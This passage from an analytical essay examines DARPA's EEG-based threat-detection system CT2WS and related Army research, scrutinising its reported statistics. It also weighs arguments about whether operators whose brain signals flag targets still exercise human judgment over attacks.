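DARPA says the five false alarms an hour were "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour", but it doesn't define a target event. If the term means real targets, then one appeared every 1.6 seconds, the system recognized about 2,097 of them an hour, and 99.8% of its alarms were correct. The count could include the same person many times, since someone walking across the scene can appear in several clips in a row.

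The term might instead cover everything the software flagged. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) interprets it this way and reports 810 false positives out of 2,304 events, which would leave 1,494 real targets an hour. DARPA's wording doesn't make clear which meaning is correct, because DARPA gives the 2,304 figure with the five false alarms, not with the 810.

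Neither interpretation fits well with what HRL reported elsewhere. Real targets made up more than 70% of what the software flagged if 2,304 is the number of targets, and 65% if it is the number of flags. In the field test that Khosla and colleagues analysed, only about 12% of the chips contained a target. DARPA may have counted each appearance of a target separately but counted repeated false alarms at the same place only once, though it doesn't explain its method.

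The system's precision in use would depend heavily on how often targets appear. Suppose a soldier uses it for an eight-hour night watch during which two intruders appear. At DARPA's rates, the system would recognize 1.8 intruders on average and raise 40 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be real. That is far below the near-perfect precision that DARPA's figures seem to imply, but it might be acceptable in a warning system, since the soldier would only have to look at five extra clips an hour. The rate of five false alarms an hour also might not hold in a quiet scene, where the operator would have fewer targets to distract them but would be bored for longer.

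### The 53% baseline

Press reports often compare the system's 91% detection rate with 53% for existing equipment. Military Embedded Systems, for example, attributes the 53% to "more traditional camera systems". The figure appears to come from DARPA's remark that soldiers using binoculars, cameras and portable radars missed 47% of targets "or greater". If so, 53% is an upper limit for a mix of equipment. DARPA did not say who measured the miss rate, or whether the targets and terrain matched those in its own tests.

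Patexia's *DARPA's new super binoculars improve threat detection* reports that the system did 42% better than standard binoculars or cameras. This is probably an arithmetic mistake. Going from 53% to 91% is a gain of 38 percentage points, or a relative improvement of 72%, but dividing 38 by 91 instead of by 53 gives 42%.

The radar patent includes an actual comparison with existing equipment, in which the Scout found 41% of targets. However, the test did not measure detection with binoculars, and it compared whole systems. CT2WS had a better view than the Scout because its camera covered all 120 degrees at once. Its higher detection rate is therefore not evidence that reading brain signals helped.

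### The missing comparison with a button

Neither DARPA nor HRL appears to have published the number of operators behind the 2012 results, the length of their sessions, how common targets were among the clips they saw, or separate results for the three test sites. The figures might come from one well-practised operator on a good day, or from dozens of soldiers over several weeks.

The most important missing test is a comparison between the EEG and a button pressed by the same operator. The operator would watch the same clips at the same speed, and the researchers would compare how many false alarms remained when each method kept the same share of targets. If the two did equally well, it would suggest that the false alarms fell because a person looked at the clips, and that the EEG cap was just one way to record what the person noticed. If the EEG did clearly better, the brain signal must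 have carried information that the button press lost, either because of the operator's timing or hesitation or because the operator never noticed some targets. DARPA said that the brain can detect things a person is not consciously aware of, but it has published no results that test this.

Khosla and colleagues say in the spacing patent that the P300 is "far more reliable" than a button press, but they report no experiment comparing the two. They base the claim on the variable delay before a press. That delay matters much less when images are shown more slowly, and HRL's own work suggests that a slower pace would have been fast enough.

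In the patent for the threat chip display, HRL Laboratories reports that a person could check 50 chips by hand in 30 seconds, and keep this up for as long as four hours, if the chips were well ranked and fewer than 20% showed targets. In the radar test, the software supplied its top 50 results every 30 seconds. An operator without an EEG cap could therefore have kept up with it by spending 0.6 seconds on each clip.

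The cap might still have saved effort. At ten a second, 50 clips take five seconds to watch, which leaves most of each half-minute for inspecting the few that stand out. HRL planned to measure the operator's workload in the third phase, and Gill Pratt, the DARPA manager who announced the results, said that the system reduced it, but the announcement includes no measurements. A useful trial would therefore also include operators who skip the rapid stream and go straight to the tiles, and would compare operators' fatigue after several hours as well as how many targets they find.

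### After the announcement

There is no public evidence that the Army issued the system to soldiers after the Night Vision Lab received it. HRL's later publications treat the EEG as one option among several. Huber and colleagues list it with computer vision and radar as a possible way to choose the clips for the threat chip display. In the radar patent, it is an optional module for reducing false alarms. The account of the field test describes an operator watching video clips and deciding which showed real targets, but it does not mention an EEG cap.

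HRL was also working on DARPA's Neovision2 programme, which aimed for a system that could recognize objects "without human supervision" by day or night, according to HRL Laboratories (2014). *A neuromorphic system for video object recognition* describes the resulting HRL system, which was designed to find and classify cars, trucks, people and boats in live video from unmanned reconnaissance platforms.

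## The view that the operator is still exercising judgment

Engineers at HRL Laboratories thought the operator did more than screen out swaying branches. The company quotes Deepak Khosla, who managed its work on CT2WS, as saying that the system keeps the operator's "brain-in-the-loop" and so detects threats that are "context-specific and operator-specific". On this view, the operator still judges what counts as a target, and the electrodes just record that judgment faster than a keyboard would.

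No single author seems to have made the whole case for this view. Parts of it come from the people who built and funded brain interfaces, from psychologists who study expert intuition, and from a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons. The psychologists and the philosopher were not writing about EEG, so their arguments may not apply to it.

### Trained expertise in the signal

The classifier works only from the viewer's scalp voltages, so it can find a missile site only if the viewer can tell missile sites from everything else. If an analyst pointed at every missile site, nobody would doubt that the analyst was exercising judgment. Supporters can fairly ask why it should matter that the computer reads a voltage instead.

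One problem is that "operator-specific" could refer to the operator's brain signals or to their expertise. The classifier's weights are specific to the operator, but they describe how that person's scalp voltages change, which may have little to do with expertise. A better-trained operator's brain should respond to more of the real targets, but Honeywell's missile-site experiment and UCSD's helipad trial used only professional analysts, so neither shows how much their training mattered. Cutting a picture into chips also removes some of the context that experts rely on.

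A system can also use someone's expertise without that person judging anything. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the 11 test scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the models applied the weights consistently. When a model scored a new patient, it used a clinician's expertise, but the clinician was not exercising judgment.

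The EEG operator is more involved than that, since they see every picture. But they are exercising judgment only if the brain response is a judgment, or at least part of one.

### Fast decisions at fires

Skilled judgment is often fast and hard to put into words. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) provided some of the best-known evidence for this in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army. They interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first described the incident without interruption. The interviewers then worked through a timeline, looking for points where the officer could have acted differently, and asked which options the officer had considered and why they chose as they did.

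The researchers identified 156 such decision points. The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. At more than 80%, they recognized the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what to do, which Klein and colleagues called recognition-primed decision making. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and many in under 30 seconds. Most officers did not feel that they had been making decisions.

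In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot but strangely quiet. The officer had no idea what was happening but ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought the cue was a mismatch between the room and the pattern the officer expected.

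This is good evidence that people can exercise judgment without weighing options or being able to explain themselves. It is weaker evidence that such judgments are correct, because the researchers did not score them. The study also relied on the officers' memories, and 11 of the incidents had happened more than three years earlier.

Even a fast decision at a fire also leaves more time to gather information. An officer could watch the smoke for up to a minute to see whether it turned white, or walk on a roof to feel whether it was spongy. An EEG operator watching ten pictures a second sees 300 in 30 seconds and gets one glance at each.

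### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions. He and Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied the errors people make when they rely on intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although they could not at first say how.

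Searching satellite pictures for objects can meet both conditions. Missile sites have a recognizable layout, and trainees can practise on pictures whose contents their instructors already know. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the experts who perform well and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly.

Recognizing an object is different from working out what it means, and the brain signal that CT2WS uses comes from the recognition. Kahneman and Klein say that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A soldier may be excellent at spotting a person in a line of trees but poor at telling whether that person is a fighter.

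Battlefields offer some reliable cues, and Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as environments where skill improves the odds without guaranteeing success. But the enemy tries to make the cues unreliable. A 2012 Diplomatic Courier article on CT2WS describes insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan who blended into villages between attacks.

Feedback is also poor. A soldier who misses a lookout may never find out, and one who flags a man with a shovel may never learn who he was. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients. He infected them, so his hunches came true. Something similar could happen if troops killed the people an operator had flagged and then counted them as fighters because the operator had flagged them.

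The expertise argument is therefore plausible for finding a missile launcher from above, and much weaker for deciding that a person is a threat.

### An act the expert can withhold

Expert intuition normally leads to an action that the expert can choose not to take. In Klein's model, recognition suggests a course of action, which the officer can then carry out, change or reject.

One rescue shows how much can happen in that second step. A semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the metal supports of a highway sign. The officer first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he pictured the danger of turning her over. In less than a minute, he rejected the harness and a second standard device for the same reason, and settled on a ladder belt, which buckles from behind. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught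 her. A machine acting on the officer's first recognition would have chosen the harness.

If the P300 comes before the brain has selected a response, as is usually thought, a neural trigger would make the computer act on the operator's recognition and skip whatever the operator might have done next.

A supporter could answer that the officers usually skipped conscious evaluation too. At most decision points, they reported going straight from recognition to action. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks judgment requires deliberation. But the officers still had to give an order, and they could stop until they gave it. The officer in the burning house did so when he abandoned his plan and pulled his crew out.

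People often fail to use this chance. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A moment's checking shows it costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities give the wrong answer, and up to 90% do at less selective ones. Still, they could have checked before answering. The EEG operator can look away or stop paying attention beforehand, but cannot withhold the response once their brain has reacted to a picture.

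In HRL's design for CT2WS, operators see the flagged clips again and click on the real targets, so Khosla's claim is reasonable for that system. But operators exercise judgment most clearly when they click, and the brain response only helps determine which clips they inspect.

### Setting the search and taking off the cap

Before the first picture appears, the operator or their commander also decides where to point the camera, what to look for and when to stop. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) argues that choices like these can amount to meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene after launch. Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much control people must have over the use of force.

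Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They don't approve each target, but the weapon still does what they intend. By the same reasoning, a commander who tells an operator to watch an empty valley for armoured vehicles has made the important judgment in advance.

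This works only if the users know what the system will respond to. Wood's weapon identifies tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground, so its users can predict its mistakes. An EEG system responds to whatever strikes the operator as relevant, and sometimes to a startling picture or a sudden change in brightness, so nobody can specify in advance as precisely what will trigger it.

Wood's argument also supports the conclusion that the commander is exercising judgment, not that the operator is. If limits set in advance are enough for human control, they would be enough even if software picked out the targets and nobody wore an EEG cap.

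Operators have some freedom to stop, but it is limited. In DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), Al Emondi, who managed a later DARPA programme on wearable brain interfaces, imagined service members putting on a headset for a mission and setting it aside afterwards. A soldier under orders may not be free to take it off earlier. Even if they are, removing it only prevents further detections and does not cancel one that has already started an attack.

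### The argument from speed

Emondi also warned that unmanned systems, AI and cyber operations might make conflicts move too fast for people to manage with existing technology, and argued that a better brain interface could let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". The RAND researchers Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels go further in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020), predicting that such interfaces could become the "only way" for people to keep a real part in wartime decisions and match the pace of machines (quoted in Enemark, *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, 2025).

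Enemark rejects this conclusion but describes a case that shows its appeal. A fighter pilot is supervising several armed drones, and the software on one of them mistakes a civilian aircraft for an enemy. If the system could detect the pilot's alarm directly, it might cancel the missile launch in time, whereas reaching for a switch would take too long. The pilot has no time for a careful decision, so the choice is between a brief human contribution and none. The brief contribution could save everyone on the aircraft.

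How often this would happen depends on how much time a brain signal saves. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Game Changers* (2017) puts the delay between deciding to respond and moving at a second or more. That can't be a general minimum, since sprinters leave the blocks within about 0.2 seconds of the starting gun. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, suggests a saving of milliseconds or even seconds. A saving of seconds is plausible for a manoeuvre that takes many hand movements, but not for pressing one button.

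The P300 doesn't begin until about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, and Columbia's classifier used a second of EEG, so a system like that may be no faster than pressing a button. Even a quicker classifier would help only when combat left too little time to press a button but enough for the brain to respond and the computer to classify the response.

The image-triage systems and CT2WS were built for searching, and their users did not have to act within a second of seeing a target. An analyst who saves an hour on a satellite image can take a few seconds to recheck each hotspot.

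Supporters of the argument from speed also tend to have a different kind of brain signal in mind. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, distinguishes an active interface, which lets a soldier fire by imagining pushing a button, from a reactive one, which detects the brain's response to a target before the soldier is aware of it. The Naval Institute article describes an interface that carries out a decision the pilot has already made, and argues that the decision should remain human. This supports the active kind. With a reactive interface, the soldier may have spotted a target without deciding to attack it.

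Humans can also contribute without a brain signal. Wood points out that anti-missile systems often work without anyone approving or supervising each interception. People still decide where and when to switch them on and what they may shoot at. Anyone who counts these advance choices as control must accept that human control can exist without a brain signal. The law of armed conflict may in any case require more than a trace of human involvement.

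Enemark's own objection is that pilots might stop feeling any difference between their thoughts and the AI's, and so never think of overriding the AI. The objection is speculative and mainly concerns devices that send information into the brain, which an EEG cap does not do.

The argument from speed is most convincing when brain signals are used to stop an attack. Gielas describes experiments that use error-related potentials, which are brain responses to seeing a machine make a mistake, to correct robots and AI systems. If a weapon used such a signal only as a veto, a false alarm would block a shot that should have gone ahead. That could be serious if the target was an incoming missile, but a false alarm in a neural trigger could start an attack on someone the operator never meant to harm.

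## The view that the operator has become a sensor

On this view, the operator of an EEG targeting system exercises no more judgment than a camera does when it picks up a person hiding in a line of trees. The computer shows a picture, the operator's brain responds, and the computer reads the response. The operator doesn't need to decide anything and, at ten pictures a second, has no chance to. Some legal writers share this view. Army engineers have gone further and proposed treating people as sensors.

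### What judgment requires

Judgment, in the sense used here, requires a person to understand reasons, be able to withhold a response, take account of new facts, and answer for the result. A smoke alarm detects smoke but can't judge whether to wake the household. Someone who smells smoke can make that judgment because they know burnt toast would explain the smell, and they can wait before shouting, change their mind when they see the toaster, and answer for their decision later.

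The officer who pulled a crew out of a burning house showed that none of this has to be slow or easy to put into words.

An operator might be viewing ten street scenes a second, looking for people with rifles. A man appears with something long on his shoulder, and the operator's brain responds.

The operator has some grasp of the reasons. They know what they are looking for, and that shapes how their brain responds. But the score doesn't show whether they saw a rifle, only saw a man and wondered, or were just startled.

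Operators cannot withhold the response once a picture has caught their attention, and they cannot revise it. If a man in the picture turns round and what looked like a target is a shovel, the computer has already recorded the response. A designer can add a way to make corrections, such as the "no target" answer in the UCSD trial, but the analysts gave that answer by pressing a button rather than through the EEG.

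The operator can answer for whether they understood the task and paid attention, but they can say very little about any one score. At this speed they see 18,000 pictures in half an hour, and they won't know which ones the computer flagged unless it shows them.

### Weighing people like instruments

The Army Research Laboratory's Privileged Sensing Framework is the clearest engineering version of the idea. It came from a programme that the Office of the Secretary of Defense began funding in 2013. The researchers objected that engineers usually treat a person's input as correct whenever it is available, although people get tired and lose concentration. In *Bidirectional Communication for Effective Human-Agent Teaming*, Marathe, Schaefer and colleagues (2018) partly blame this habit for the failure of many human-machine systems outside the laboratory. Their framework treats a person as "a special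 class of sensor" who no longer has the final say by default.

"Privileging" an input means giving it more influence, or special rights, depending on who or what supplied it, the task and the goal. Sensors worn by the operator would help the system estimate how well the operator is working. *Taming the Torrent* (Perconti and Morris, 2016) shows the framework applied to target recognition. Three computer vision programs, an expert and a novice score the same rapid stream of images, and the framework combines their scores into one identification.

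A related project at the laboratory used such weighting to combine computer vision with people's EEG and key presses (Marathe, Files and colleagues, 2017, *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*). For each image and each source, the software divides belief between "target", "not a target" and "can't tell". It sets these shares from the source's score and past accuracy, so an unreliable source has a large "can't tell" share.

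Call the three shares t, n and u. The software combines two sources using Dempster's rule, a standard formula for merging uncertain evidence:

combined t = (t₁t₂ + t₁u₂ + u₁t₂) / (1 − t₁n₂ − n₁t₂)

The top line adds up the ways in which at least one source indicates a target and the other doesn't contradict it. The bottom line removes the cases where the two sources conflict and rescales the rest.

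Suppose an operator's EEG gives 50% "target", 10% "not a target" and 40% "can't tell", while computer vision gives 10%, 70% and 20%. The combined result is about 30% "target" and 58% "not a target", which favors the computer's assessment over the operator's. The result would be the same if the two sets of numbers were swapped, because the formula doesn't distinguish the person from the computer. If the operator's EEG gave 100% "can't tell", the combined result would be the computer's own.

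In *The Privileged Sensing Framework*, Marathe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2018) tested the framework in simulations, which they present as proof of concept, and found that people and machines together became faster and more accurate. Simulations can show that weighting helps when the system has good estimates of each source's reliability, but good estimates are much harder to get for a tired soldier.

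The HIVE project looked for signs of a person's reliability in the EEG. Seventeen people searched pictures of a cluttered office, and the researchers compared their hit rates over three-minute stretches with the strength of their alpha rhythm, a brain oscillation of 8 to 12 cycles a second. In some people the hit rate rose as alpha strengthened, and in others it fell. The link was strongest in the people who performed worst overall. A system would therefore have to learn each operator's pattern, and the researchers didn't yet know whether that pattern would last from one day to the next.

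### Armed and unarmed people

Another HIVE experiment tested whether a classifier's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Volunteers watched scenes of a simulated desert city at two per second, much slower than in image triage, and pressed a button when they saw a person with a weapon. In one condition everyone who appeared was armed, and in the other half were unarmed.

Adding unarmed people made both the volunteers' key presses and the EEG classifier less accurate. The researchers then measured the classifier's confidence by how far each score lay from the cutoff. When they kept only the most confident classifications, the error rate fell to nearly zero for armed people and for empty scenes. For unarmed people, it stayed high at every level of confidence.

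This is a serious problem for any system that uses confidence to weight brain signals. An unarmed person in a mostly empty city is rare, and relevant to someone looking for armed people, so they probably evoke much the same response as an armed person. Marathe, Files and colleagues found that labelling the low-confidence pictures by hand reduced all three kinds of error. But that check can't help an unarmed person whom the classifier confidently marks as armed, because nobody looks at that picture again.

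### Whether a weighted input can be an authority

The laboratory doesn't accept that its framework demotes people. Its statement *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017) calls the human both "a primary, critical and central authority" and a sensor. The system is meant to step in when a person's decision would lead to "dysfunction or even catastrophe".

These claims are compatible if "central" just means "important". But having authority normally involves more than being important. Court officers carry out a judge's ruling even when they think it is mistaken, because the judge has authority over the case. An operator whose input is weighted by its estimated accuracy is in the position of a witness, who has only as much influence as their evidence deserves.

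A defender could point out that members of a committee share authority even though the others can outvote them. But committee members can hear each other's reasons and try to change each other's minds. An operator can't argue with a formula, and may not know that it has reduced their weight. Perconti and Morris's design does, however, include feedback to the operator.

The "special rights" that the framework allows could also give a person real authority. For example, designers could require the operator's agreement before any attack, however tired the operator seems. The operator would then have a veto over attacks, rather than just one weighted input among several. So the laboratory's claim could be true of some systems built on the framework, but the framework doesn't guarantee it.

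Weighting people by reliability also requires knowing the right answers in advance. The HIVE researchers needed images with known contents to measure how reliable a person was. This method can measure how reliably an operator spots a rifle, but not how reliably they judge whether soldiers may attack the person holding it, since that question often has no agreed answer.

How much weight a system gives a person's input is separate from whether the person exercised judgment in providing it. *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (Seo and Kia, 2023) proposes a tracking system in which people watch a target and sketch a loop around the area where they think it is. The software treats the sketch as one more source of data, but drawing it is a deliberate act, and the person can wait until they are sure. With a neural trigger, the brain signal alone determines whether the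 attack starts, even though the operator may never have decided to start one.

### Reading a soldier's interest

The laboratory later worked on systems that don't need a stream of pictures. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers train tech tools based on Soldier sensory data* (2021) describes a "human-interest detector" that uses EEG. The laboratory combined this work with eye tracking, which shows what the person was looking at when the brain responded. The aim was to give soldiers and robots a better shared understanding of their surroundings, and the 2021 statement doesn't mention choosing targets for attack.

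Touryan and Lee (2021), in *Cognition and Neuroergonomics Collaborative Technology Alliance Final Report*, describe a system that records where people look as they move around and classifies the brain response to each glance. It then marks on a shared map the objects that seem to interest them, and notes whether the interest came from one person or the group. In a virtual test, one group had motorcycles as its target and another had Humvees, a type of military vehicle. When the researchers pooled the brain scores and ranked the types of object, each group's target ranked first.

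This is closer to pure sensing than image triage is. An analyst in a triage session knows they are searching each burst of pictures, whereas a soldier on patrol may glance at a motorcycle for many reasons. The map could also mark an object as interesting to the group even though no member had decided to report it.

The laboratory has taken a similar approach to weapons. Tweedell's *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems* (2022) presents a project on "opportunistic sensing" of how soldiers and intelligent weapons interact. Other researchers use people's brain responses as labels to train computer vision models.

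### Stopping people from thinking too hard

Sajda and colleagues preferred EEG to a button press partly because viewers who had to respond might "over-analyze" an image and set a higher threshold for calling it a target than the designers wanted. They also suggested that if a viewer found a target and kept studying the picture, the computer could detect the recognition in the EEG and move on to the next picture, "forcing him/her to effectively lower their decision threshold".

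Critics can fairly read this as a proposal to remove judgment. The "over-analysis" it aims to prevent is what a careful person does when a shape could be a missile launcher or a lorry. Preventing it removes the extra second in which that person would notice a reason for doubt and hold back.

Sajda and colleagues would probably not agree that judgment disappears. They describe the EEG as a way to detect "the subject's decision" without waiting for an action. But they mean only the decision about whether a picture contains something interesting, not about what anyone should do next. Columbia's system leaves final confirmation to the user.

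The better reply is that a first sort should be lenient. Let M be the cost of missing a target, F the cost of a false alarm and p the chance that a picture contains a target. Flagging the picture is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a missile site is 99 times as bad as wasting a few seconds on an empty field, an analyst should flag any picture with more than a 1% chance of showing one. An analyst who waits until they are fairly sure is doing the job badly, however thoughtful they are. But if flagging a picture starts an attack, and a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as letting a real target go, the threshold rises to 90%, and the designers should want the operator to take the extra second.

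This reply justifies a low threshold, but it does not justify taking the choice away from the viewer. An agency could set a similarly low threshold by telling analysts to press the button whenever they are in doubt, and the analysts would understand that rule and could depart from it. With EEG, whoever sets the classifier's cutoff decides how much doubt is enough to flag an image.

### What sensors cannot do

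The operator is a "special class of sensor" because, unlike a camera, they understand what they have been asked to do. If a commander announces that friendly troops in blue armbands have entered the valley, the operator can start discounting them at once, whereas someone would have to reprogram the camera's software. Marathe, Schaefer and colleagues want people in their systems largely because people adapt to unfamiliar situations far better than the machines the researchers had in mind.

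Unlike cameras, operators also choose to take part, at least to some degree. The volunteers in the HIVE experiments gave informed consent. A soldier has less freedom, but can still object to an order or report that the system keeps flagging farmers.

An operator can also notice things that nobody asked about. Someone searching for missile launchers may see children next to one and understand immediately why that matters. The EEG score can't convey this, because the classifier only estimates whether the picture contained something of interest. The operator has to report the children, and the report can affect the attack only if the system waits for it.

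## The view that everything depends on what follows the signal

On a third view, whether a person is still exercising judgment depends on what happens after the classifier flags a picture. Two otherwise identical systems could use the same EEG cap, pictures and classifier, but one shows the operator the picture again and waits for an answer, while the other opens fire. On this view, the brain response is an early piece of evidence, and human judgment stays in the loop only if someone gets to assess that evidence before it leads to harm.

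Vernon Lawhern, a statistician at the Army Research Laboratory, holds something close to this view. In AFCEA's *For Combat-Ready Robots, Add a Dash of Humanity*, he says AI could perhaps act alone when little is at stake, as when a robot vacuum bumps into furniture, but a person should be in the loop when a mistake could be catastrophic. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argues that users of military brain interfaces must always be able to override them and have time to decide. Users also need to see what they would be overriding.

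### Four uses of the same signal

A brain response could rank images, alert a soldier, confirm a target or fire a weapon. These uses differ in who can stop the process, what that person can see and how long they have:

| Use | Who can stop it | What they can see | Time to decide | Publicly known to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking images | The analyst | The flagged place and the whole picture around it | Minutes or more | Yes, as prototypes |
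| Alerting a soldier | The soldier | The flagged clips, and sometimes live video | Usually seconds | Yes, as prototypes and in a simulator |
| Confirming a target | Whoever is about to fire | Perhaps only that the target is "confirmed" | Perhaps seconds | No |
| Firing directly | Nobody, once the brain has responded | Irrelevant | None | No |

Ranking gives people the most control. In the UCSD helipad trial, as Makeig describes it, the software coloured the likely target areas on a map a few seconds after each burst, and the analyst could pan and zoom anywhere. A false alarm takes a moment of the analyst's attention.

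CT2WS brought the signal closer to the fighting, but it still let the operator check the flagged clips. *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems* (Ries, Gibson and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar arrangement that the Army Research Laboratory tried in a simulated military vehicle. The vehicle stopped at each junction in a virtual city, and its commander looked for a person with a gun. At half of the junctions, the commander steered a camera around the scene by hand. At the others, the commander watched a rapid stream of clips while a classifier scored the EEG, and then checked the three clips with the highest scores.

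At five clips a second, 14 people took 14 seconds on average to find the target, compared with 38 seconds with the camera, and were about equally accurate. Those 14 seconds presumably include the check, so checking didn't cancel out the gain in speed. At two clips a second, five people saved no time.

The brain signal may account for little of the gain. In an earlier experiment without EEG, 16 people were 99% accurate when they watched sequences of ten clips at two a second, compared with 85% when they steered the camera. They did better largely because someone had already picked out the places worth looking at.

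A brain response could also confirm a target that a person or program has already chosen, just before someone fires. There is no public sign that anyone has built such a system. Warrior Maven's *Army AI Uses Human Brain as a Combat Sensor* comes close to describing one when it suggests that soldiers' pooled responses could help call in air support or "direct ground fires". But this is speculation about a future use, and the Army research director the article quotes says only that the brain can be part of a "sensing network".

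EEG looks badly suited to confirming that someone is armed. In the HIVE experiment with armed and unarmed people, Marathe and colleagues found that the classifier labeled 39% of the unarmed people as targets. The volunteers saw equal numbers of armed and unarmed people, so even if the classifier had detected every armed person, only 72% of the people it marked would have been armed. If there were ten unarmed people for every armed one, that share would fall to about 20%. Newer classifiers may do better, but the problem is unlikely to be confined to this experiment. In *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015) expect most real environments to contain non-targets that share many features with targets and evoke similar brain activity.

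Koecke describes a hypothetical neural trigger. A soldier watches a rapid stream of pictures from a remote-controlled ground vehicle armed with a machine gun, and the gun fires as soon as the computer detects the brain's response to a target. The soldier can disconnect from the system at any time but can't cancel a shot once their brain has responded, which Koecke thinks makes the weapon unlawful. Koecke accepts that such weapons may never appear. There is no public sign that anyone has built one, although armies keep much of their research secret.

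Adding a two-second delay and a cancel button would give the soldier a veto in principle. But at ten pictures a second, 20 more pictures would go by during the delay. The soldier would need to see the flagged picture again, and the stream would probably have to stop while they looked. The design would then include a second look by the soldier, though a very short one.

### Why a poor signal can still help an analyst

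The results of the UCSD trial show how the same flags could be useful to an analyst and disastrous in a weapon. These figures come from Makeig's counts:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helipads flagged | 93 | 103 | 100 |
| False positives | 5,149 | 1,859 | 2,153 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Share of all chips flagged | 32% | 12% | 13% |
| Share of all helipads flagged | 88% | 90% | 88% |

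Most of these flags probably came from the analysts' button presses, but acting on them would have the same consequences if they had come from EEG alone.

With a precision of 5.2%, about 18 of every 19 flags are wrong, but they would still help Analyst 2. If checking a chip takes one second, checking the 1,962 flagged chips would take 33 minutes and could turn up 90% of the helipads, while checking all 16,813 chips would take more than four and a half hours. Even after adding the 37 minutes for the rapid session, the analyst would save well over three hours.

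If every flag started an attack, analyst 2's flags would cause 18 attacks on places without a helipad for each helipad hit, and analyst 1's would cause 55. The UCSD team never proposed anything like this, and anyone designing a weapon would choose a stricter cutoff, which would reduce the false alarms but also miss more helipads. Still, analyst 2's precision of 5.2% is far below the 90% that an attack required in the earlier example.

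Many of the false positives may have been close to a helipad. An analyst who zoomed in would probably still notice the helipad, but a weapon aimed at the wrong chip would hit whatever stood next to the helipad.

Rarer targets would make the precision even lower. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of chips that contain a target, then

precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Take a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which are close to the figures for analysts 2 and 3, and apply them to 100,000 chips:

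| | 1 chip in 100 has a target | 1 chip in 10,000 has a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 10 |
| Hits | 900 | 9 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 0.09% |

An analyst would have roughly 10,000 flags to check in either case. When targets are rare, that is a lot of work to find nine, but less than checking all 100,000 chips. With a neural trigger, the number of wrongful attacks for every correct one would rise from 11 to 1,111 when targets are rare.

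Even in the UCSD trial's helipad-rich area, only about one chip in 150 contained a target, so most real searches would be closer to the right-hand column. The hit and false-alarm rates might change too, but even finding all ten of the rare targets would raise precision only to 0.1%. For nine in ten attacks to be correct, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 100,000 chips.

### The places that nobody checks

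A second look catches false alarms but not targets that the system failed to flag. According to Makeig, triage is meant to let analysts search only the areas most likely to contain targets. It saves time because they don't search the rest.

The 14,851 chips that the system didn't flag for analyst 2 included 11 helipads. That is one in 1,350, compared with one in 19 among the flagged chips, so a busy analyst would be right to start with the flagged ones and might never reach the others. A supervisor who spot-checked 500 unflagged chips at random would have only about a 31% chance of finding even one of the missed helipads.

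The missed targets are also likely to be the hardest to see. Ries and colleagues measured each armed soldier's visibility by counting how many of 13 volunteers spotted the soldier when clips were shown at five a second. The classifier's scores fell as the soldiers became harder to see, for example because they were far away or partly hidden. A ranked list therefore tends to put the best-hidden enemies near the bottom, although a slow, careful look would help most with them.

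Some targets may never reach the viewer. Ries and colleagues considered using a standard program that picks out eye-catching parts of a scene, but in a sample picture it marked many features and missed the target. They chose the clips by hand and made sure to include the target, so their simulator results don't account for targets that a filter would miss.

Unflagged places can also contain reasons not to attack, such as a school next to a missile launcher. An analyst who zooms out from the launcher will probably see the school, but one who works quickly through a list of separate image chips may not. A second look therefore has to cover the area around the flagged chip as well as the chip itself.

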